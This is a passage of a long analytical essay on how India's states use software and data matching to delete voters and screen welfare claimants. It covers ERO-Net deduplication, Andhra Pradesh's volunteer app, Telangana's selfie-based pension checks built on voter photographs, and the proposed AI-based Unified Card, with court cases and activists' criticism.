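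They did so constantly in a 2015 pilot of the same clean-up programme in the state of Bihar. The software flagged 3,754,648 possible duplicates, and field verification confirmed 247,789 of them, or 6.6%. The Leaflet's *Supreme Court issues notice in petition alleging arbitrary deletion* reports that Kodali's appeal cited this as a failure rate of 92%. That figure probably overstates the software's errors, because every real pair of duplicates contains one entry that should stay. If the count included both entries in each pair, at most 50% of the flags could have been confirmed, and Bihar's confirmed duplicates would be about 13% of that maximum. Still, most of the flags were wrong, and field checks kept those voters on the roll, so the software only assisted officials in Bihar. If Hyderabad's officers removed people from a similar list without visiting them, the software did more than assist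 there, but the Commission has published no comparable figures for Telangana.

Even if officials rarely overruled the software, that alone wouldn't prove Kodali's case, since they should also rarely overrule software that is nearly always right. Someone would have to visit a random sample of the deleted voters to find out whether the software was right.

The Special Intensive Revision, a much larger exercise that the Commission began in Bihar in June 2025 and then extended to other states, offers better evidence of how officials treat flags. It requires voters to trace themselves or a relative to rolls from about 2002, or to produce documents. In West Bengal, software flagged 13.1 million people over discrepancies in names, ages or family links. The Commission told the Supreme Court that registration officers signed each notice "after application of mind". But two of those officers told The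 Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. At 4,000 notices in an eight-hour day, one person would have about seven seconds for each, and four people would have about half a minute.

These notices summoned people to a hearing and did not delete them. So in West Bengal the software largely determined who had to prove their right to vote, while officials decided who lost it. IANS's *48.88 lakh voters cleared for inclusion in final rolls in Telangana* (2026) reports that officials in Telangana had held 6.19 million hearings by 29 September 2026 and cleared 4.89 million of those voters, or 79%. Officials there seem to have really reviewed these cases, but anyone who did not complete the process would be left off the final roll, so the software's flag was enough to exclude a voter who never got the notice or couldn't take the day off work.

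### Proving mass error without the records

The High Court ruled against Kodali for lack of proof, and it also refused him the log that might have provided it. Without the log, an outsider can't tell which names came from the software's list, or whether an official did anything after the software flagged a name and before the name was deleted.

But Kodali could have proved part of the case in another way. Electoral rolls are open to inspection, so researchers could have compared the rolls from before and after the clean-up, picked a few hundred missing names at random and visited the addresses. People who had moved would have been hard to trace, and the survey could not have shown why each name disappeared. It could still have given a rough minimum for the number of eligible voters removed, which neither the petition nor the RTI documents provide. The judges had some reason to want more than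 totals, but less reason to treat the deletions themselves as unproved, since the shrinking roll was public.

The judges' remedy, that individuals can reapply, is also limited. Reapplying may restore someone's vote at the next election, but it doesn't reveal what went wrong, so the same error can happen again. In *Syed Qutubuddin Masood v. The Election Commission of India* (Telangana High Court, 2026), a Hyderabad voter described asking in May 2024 why officials had removed him and his family, who had decided it and whether anyone had visited. (He may be the S.Q. Masood of the ration card case, but the order doesn't confirm it.) He got no answer, wrote twice more, and was told to use the form for first-time voters. In June 2026 the court dismissed his petition too and directed him to the new revision.

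The Goa bench of the Bombay High Court has since taken a tougher line. *Software cannot override law in voter deletion* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the bench held that administrative software cannot override election law, after ERO-Net rejected a family's change-of-address forms and they had to register as new voters. The ruling supports Kodali's view that the legal power belongs to the registration officer, but it doesn't establish a right to see the code.

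### Kodali on ERO-Net

Kodali returned to the subject in an article for The Wire during the new revision, and traced the revision's deletions back to Telangana in 2015. Kodali argues that the rules for maintaining a voter roll should be public, and that people should be able to check that officials follow them. Because the rules are secret, Kodali could only guess why the revision excluded so many voters. One guess was that the software compared names too strictly.

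Reporting from West Bengal suggests this was at least partly right. The software converted the 2002 rolls from Bengali script into English before comparing them. Many Oraon tribal families spell their surname "Xalxo", but the software produced "Khalkho" and flagged them. Anyone who knew the community could have spotted this if the rules or test results had been published.

The Commission's own account of its software is another argument for outside checks. In November 2025 it told the Supreme Court that many of the entries its duplicate-finding software flagged were not duplicates, and that it had last used the software in 2023. The Reporters' Collective found that eight days later the Commission switched the software back on without issuing written instructions for officials. In October 2026 the Commission cited trade secrets in refusing to disclose even the name and version of the software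 used in the revision, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam.

Publishing everything would let someone who wanted two votes adjust their details to avoid a match. This is a reason to withhold some of the exact thresholds, but a poor reason to hide a rule that honest families need to know to answer a notice, such as the requirement that a parent be 18 to 45 years older than the voter.

Kodali's account of how ERO-Net is designed rests on much weaker evidence. Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian software company, claimed in its 2024–25 annual report to be behind ERO-Net 2.0. Kodali cites a 1993 paper in which the company's engineers concluded that bottom-up modelling suits an organisation, while top-down modelling suits a whole society. "Assuming" that the company applied these ideas, Kodali infers that ERO-Net is a top-down system. But Kodali offers no evidence that anyone used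 the three-decade-old paper to design the software.

News reports show, independently of the paper, that control has moved to the centre. A deputy chief electoral officer told The Reporters' Collective that only the Commission in Delhi could use ERO-Net's duplicate-finding module. In September 2026, Maharashtra's election chief asked for changes to the software so that registration officers could decide on flagged voters themselves, and an official said the Commission had agreed, according to The New Indian Express' *Maharashtra CEO writes to EC seeking more powers for EROs* (2026). Two of the three election commissioners had also objected internally to the centralisation, according to The New Indian Express' *ERONet at centre of ECI dispute over control of electoral-roll database* (2026).

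Kodali's preference for local control is harder to defend in full. They accept that an officer who sees only one constituency can't find a voter who is also registered in another, so some central search is necessary. Local officials can also fail voters when no software is involved. In Hyderabad in 2015, local officers didn't visit, and a local office held the undelivered notices. Giving the final decision back to registration officers would help only if they had time to check and outsiders could see what they did.

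Telangana still falls short on the second condition. By late November 2026, officials had received 7.9 million applications to delete names and rejected 6.4 million of them (Nizamuddin, 2026, *Over 6 Lakh Voter Names Deleted in Telangana Since Jan. 1*). So many rejections suggest that someone is exercising judgment, but officials have not released the detailed records needed to check this.

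## How data gathered for other purposes came to affect benefits

The 2015 clean-up of Telangana's voter roll used welfare records to check voters. A few years later, the state used voters' photographs to check pensioners. Kodali objects to this kind of reuse on legal and privacy grounds. It can also cause mistakes, because a record that is good enough for its first purpose may be misleading when used for another. An electricity bill is correct if it charges the right amount for the power that went through a meter. But if a state treats a high bill as proof that a family isn't poor, three poor families who share a meter may all lose their benefits.

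### The Andhra Pradesh volunteers' app

In 2019 the new YSR Congress Party (YSRCP) government of Andhra Pradesh set up a corps of village and ward volunteers, about 256,000 according to ThePrint. Each looked after 50 or more households in their own village or town ward, delivered pensions and rations, and helped people apply for welfare schemes.

The volunteers also collected data on their phones. In July 2023, while opposition politicians were accusing them of misusing it, Kodali examined the code of their app in an article for The News Minute, *How much data do village and ward volunteers in Andhra Pradesh collect*. The code shows which details a volunteer can enter, so Kodali could work out what the state wanted to know without seeing the database. The app had fields for religion, caste and sub-caste, GPS-tagged photographs, and why someone had dropped out of school. Health forms covered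 pregnancy and HIV status, and another form counted dairy animals. Volunteers had to re-verify each household every six months using Aadhaar. The app also recorded which WhatsApp groups the volunteers themselves belonged to.

Kodali traced this to the 2016 Smart Pulse Survey, in which the previous Telugu Desam Party (TDP) government aimed to survey about 14.8 million households. Its app collected answers about land, vehicles, refrigerators, electricity bills, government jobs and income tax, and the state matched them with its State Resident Data Hub. According to Kodali, officials then used several of these answers to exclude people from welfare schemes.

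In *'Real-Time' Governance in AP*, an opinion piece for The Quint, Kodali described the check as a six-step algorithm. It looks for:

- land above a set acreage
- a house larger than 1,500 square feet
- an electricity bill above 2,000 rupees
- a four-wheeled vehicle
- a government job
- income tax payments

The state looks up these facts in other departments' databases by Aadhaar number and rejects the claim if the family seems too well off. Similar names should therefore cause less trouble than in Samagra Vedika, although a wrongly entered Aadhaar number could still link a family to someone else's car. A fixed limit can also exclude a poor family even when every record is correct, as with the shared meter.

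The code is good evidence of what the app could collect, but it doesn't show how many of the fields volunteers filled in, or that anyone's answer about health or cattle ever affected a benefit. In the News Minute article, Kodali worried mainly that the ruling party could use the data to profile voters. They noted that the TDP had faced a similar accusation before the 2019 elections, when police booked the company behind the party's app for allegedly stealing voter and welfare data.

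### Did volunteers refuse benefits to opposition supporters?

TDP loyalists in the village of Vejendla told ThePrint that the volunteers denied them government benefits and were "Jagan's agents", referring to the chief minister, Jagan Mohan Reddy. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but some people also took similar complaints to court.

Several of those cases concerned YSR Cheyutha, a scheme that paid 75,000 rupees over four years to women aged 45 to 60 from disadvantaged castes, tribes and minorities. Some had received the first instalment and then nothing more, without notice. Others never got on the list. They blamed political pressure. The state replied that it chose beneficiaries through "six step validation", after which a volunteer and local officials authenticated each woman. It said it had a grievance procedure and meant to support every eligible woman without discrimination.

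In *Shaik John Bee, vs The State Of Andhra Pradesh* (2021), Justice Battu Devanand of the state's High Court held that stopping payments without notice or enquiry was illegal, and ordered the state to pay the women who met the criteria. The judge warned against spending public money on political considerations, but blamed the "inaction" of some officers and did not expressly find that the refusals were politically motivated.

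Villagers from Garapadu in Guntur district brought another case over the same scheme. They claimed that they had been removed from the list for political reasons and that volunteers now made choices village officials used to make, according to Mirchi9, a news and entertainment site. At a hearing in May 2022, the court questioned why volunteers were selecting beneficiaries and asked for their service rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP High Court hears petition against YSR Cheyutha benefits* (2022).

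In his Quint article, Kodali claims that the YSRCP hired party sympathisers as volunteers and officially shared the data they collected with its legislators, but he cites no document for either claim. The government denied misusing the data. According to South First (2023), its department for village and ward secretariats said that the information went straight to the state's data centre and that department staff could not see it. This response addressed privacy but not the refused benefits.

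If the allegations are true, people, not software, made these refusals. A volunteer who lives among 50 households can usually find out how they vote without an app. The refusals are therefore weak evidence against algorithms, and they lend some support to Jayesh Ranjan's argument for automated checks over local officials' discretion. Replacing Samagra Vedika with someone who visits households would be little improvement if that person worked for the ruling party.

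They do support Kodali's complaint about secrecy. A woman whose second instalment never came couldn't tell whether a database listed too much land under her name or a volunteer had dropped her, and the judgment doesn't give the reason. A written notice explaining why would have helped her in either case.

In March 2024 the Election Commission barred the volunteers from distributing cash benefits, according to a court order that LiveLaw published. The following month, South First's *How YSRCP is circumventing ECI ban on volunteers to segregate voters* (2024) described an effort to sort households by party affiliation to woo them. This is closer to the voter profiling Kodali had feared than to denying anyone a pension. The YSRCP lost the election that May, and Deccan Chronicle later described the volunteer system as dismantled.

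The databases remained after the TDP returned to power. The party launched a Unified Family Survey to build a constantly updated record of every household, with door-to-door visits scheduled until January 2026, South First reported. In September 2026 the engineering institute IIT-Kanpur presented a "Family Score", an AI system that uses data the government already holds to identify households in need. Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) says the institute demonstrated it with the Andhra Pradesh government as a faster and cheaper alternative to surveys. The system might find poor families who never apply, but it would also repeat any mistakes in the existing records.

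### A selfie to prove a pensioner is alive

Governments that pay pensions need to know when a pensioner dies, so pensioners have to show each year that they are still alive. In November 2019 Telangana launched a way to do this by phone, which it later called Real Time Digital Authentication of Identity (RTDAI).

A pensioner takes a selfie in a state government app. The software first checks for "liveness", meaning whether the camera is pointed at a person rather than a picture. It compares the pensioner's name and other details with stored records, then compares the selfie with a stored photograph and gives the two faces a similarity score. If the score is high enough and the other checks succeed, the pensioner doesn't have to visit an office.

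As with matching names, someone has to decide what score counts as a match. *Voter ID Data Was Used To Build Telangana's Facial Recognition System* (Rizwan, 2025) reports sample results from the state's own documents, in which some correct matches scored above 90% but other photographs of the same person scored only 34% to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 34% would let those people through, but it would also make it easier for a relative to collect a dead pensioner's money. The samples show that the system sometimes fails to recognise people, but not how often, because nobody has said how the state picked them or how many other comparisons it ran.

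None of the reporting on RTDAI describes anyone who lost a pension because of a failed match. Someone whose selfie failed could presumably still have gone to an office, since the service was meant to save that trip. It is also unclear how many of the users were poor. A sample check published by The News Minute shows a "PPO ID", which probably refers to a retired government employee's pension payment order, not a welfare pension.

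### Where the photographs came from

On 28 August 2025 Kodali complained to Telangana's chief electoral officer, C. Sudarshan Reddy, that the state had taken the stored photographs from voter ID cards. The evidence included a February 2023 presentation by the state's IT department, which Kodali had found on a government training institute's website. According to The Reporters' Collective, the presentation described how the state had extended RTDAI from pensions to college admissions and tried it on voters at ten polling booths in 2020. The transport department also used RTDAI to renew driving licences.

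S.Q. Masood, the activist who took the ration card cancellations to the Supreme Court, supplied other documents from an RTI request. The most specific is an invoice from Posidex, the company that built Samagra Vedika. It bills the state for connecting the pension check to election department data, and for using Amazon's cloud service "to compare live photo with EPIC card photo". (EPIC is the official name for a voter ID card.)

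Two Posidex executives gave The Reporters' Collective different answers. Venkat Reddy, the chief executive, said that as far as he knew the app did not use Election Commission data, and that his company had supplied only a small component that did not use any database. The invoice contradicts this. G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, the managing director, said that the government chose the datasets and ran the app in its own data centre, and that Posidex had no access to the data. His account is easier to reconcile with the invoice, since a company can write software for a database without keeping the data. It does not settle whether the photographs were sent to Amazon's servers for comparison. Rao appears to be the state official who defended Samagra Vedika in 2020.

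The chief electoral officer, Sudarshan Reddy, then confirmed the central claim in a letter to the Election Commission on 23 September 2025. He wrote that from March 2019 to July 2021 the state had used voter data to compare pensioners' details and photographs, as The Reporters' Collective reported. The data covered 216,488 people. Reddy said his office hadn't known about this use. When he asked the state whether private companies had received the data, it replied without answering the question.

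Kodali thought the state had probably kept the photographs from the 2015 transfer of voter data or got them through the 2020 polling trial, but Sudarshan Reddy's letter points to a data connection his own office had provided so that public service centres could print voter cards. Kodali was therefore right that the state had reused the photographs, but may have been wrong about how it got them. The route described in the letter is arguably more worrying for anyone designing safeguards, because the connection had a legitimate purpose and the office that supplied it didn't notice that it was being used for another. It is unclear which photographs RTDAI used after July 2021.

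Kodali argues that election law lets officials collect voter data "solely for electoral purposes", and that using it to recognise faces elsewhere also violates the right to privacy. According to South First's *‘Telangana misused EPIC photos for facial recognition system, deleting voters,’ activist alleges* (2025), Kodali asked the electoral officer to stop sharing the data, have other agencies delete the photographs, explain the legal basis within 15 days, disclose which records the state had received, and commission an independent inquiry. Kodali told Rizwan that they would go to court over facial recognition in elections if the Commission did nothing.

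The state could have asked pensioners for a reference photograph when they signed up, instead of using the voter roll. This would have offered the same convenience, which is the usual answer to this argument and matters a good deal to an 80-year-old who would otherwise have to travel to an office. The photograph would also have been more recent, which tends to make matching more reliable.

Errors will matter more if the check becomes compulsory. Telangana Today's *Facial recognition to be mandatory for pensioners, welfare scheme beneficiaries soon* reported in December 2025 that the state was planning to make it so, to identify genuine recipients and curb irregularities. The postal department has also planned face checks for more than four million people on Aasara, the state's welfare pension, partly because elderly people have trouble with the existing authentication, according to Telangana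 Today's *Aasara pensioners in Telangana to soon get payments through facial recognition*. A face check could well reduce exclusion errors among people whose fingerprints no longer scan, but that depends on what happens to those who fail it. If the check is mandatory and there is no alternative, people with low scores would miss a payment.

### The Unified Card

On 28 May 2026 Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered officials to create a single card for every resident showing all the welfare benefits they receive. Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana* describes a larger project behind the card, in which officials would run a special drive to collect data on every individual and family and use it for an AI-based profiling system that tracks beneficiaries continuously. They would also link people's health profiles and the results of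 the state's 2024 caste survey, and look into issuing a state identity number similar to Aadhaar.

The chief minister's reasons were much the same as those for Samagra Vedika a decade earlier. He said that AI analysis would make welfare more transparent, get benefits to the right people and identify those who were ineligible. He also wanted to measure what each scheme achieved and to replace the separate cards that departments issue. That last aim has not yet been met, since the smart ration cards he launched in August have their own QR codes, according to Hindustan Times.

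He added that the system would "eliminate human interface" in welfare delivery, according to News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create “one stop multi purpose Unified Card”* (2026). The published accounts of the order don't say whether he meant removing middlemen who want bribes and volunteers who favour one party, which would help poor families, or removing the officials who check whether the computer is right. Removing those officials would bring back the problem that the Supreme Court tried to fix when it ordered home visits for cancelled ration cards.

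Telangana plans to send information from every death certificate it issues automatically to the database for Cheyutha, its social security pensions (a separate programme from the Andhra Pradesh scheme of that name). Action would then follow, according to an official release reported by The Federal. This is a sensible reuse of data, because the state shouldn't pay pensions to the dead and a grieving family shouldn't have to fill in another form. But if the software matches the certificate to a living person with a similar name, that person loses their pension. A letter or visit before the payment stops would catch most such mistakes at little cost, because the pensioner could show that they are alive.

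In their July letter, the Internet Freedom Foundation and ASEEM asked the chief minister to put the card and the identity number on hold until the legislature passed a law for them. South First reported that the two groups read the plan as removing human oversight from decisions about food, pensions, healthcare and scholarships. They wanted the state to publish an assessment of the privacy risks and consult the public first. They also asked it to restore benefits to people it had wrongly excluded, and to guarantee human review and a working grievance procedure before refusing anyone a benefit. Kodali has made no known statement on the card.

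They mainly argue that a government may not pool data it collected for one purpose and use it for another unless a law specifically and narrowly allows it, and that joining separate records into a profile is a new intrusion even if the state collects nothing new. Their clearest example is the caste survey, which also recorded political information. Caste can be relevant to welfare because some scholarships are only for particular groups, but it is much harder to see why a pension office would need to know anything about a family's politics. People who expect their survey answers to affect their benefits also have a reason to answer less honestly, which would make the survey less useful for its original purpose.

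As an alternative, the groups want each department to keep its own data. Departments could still check eligibility. For example, the food department could ask the transport department whether a particular person owns a car and receive only a yes or no. Fewer officials could then browse a family's combined records, though the answer would still be wrong if the software had mixed up two people's records.

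Telangana is already using AI in this way, ahead of the card. In Jammikunta, a town in Karimnagar district, municipal officials had picked 500 applicants for 500 new public flats. In July 2026 the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy reported that an AI-based "360-degree" check by the officials' superiors had marked 152 of the applicants, about 30%, as ineligible because of plots, farmland, bank deposits or other property in their names. The newspaper presented this mostly as a success in catching people who had lied on their forms, and some of the 152 surely had. No one has published how many of the matches were correct.

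When the rejected applicants came to argue, officials showed them the list of assets the system had found, whereas Bismillah Bee's family had needed an activist's help to trace the car they lost their ration card over. But the flat applicants still have to disprove the match themselves. The municipal commissioner said that anyone who obtains a "no-objection" showing that the property isn't theirs can go back on the list for the second round of flats.
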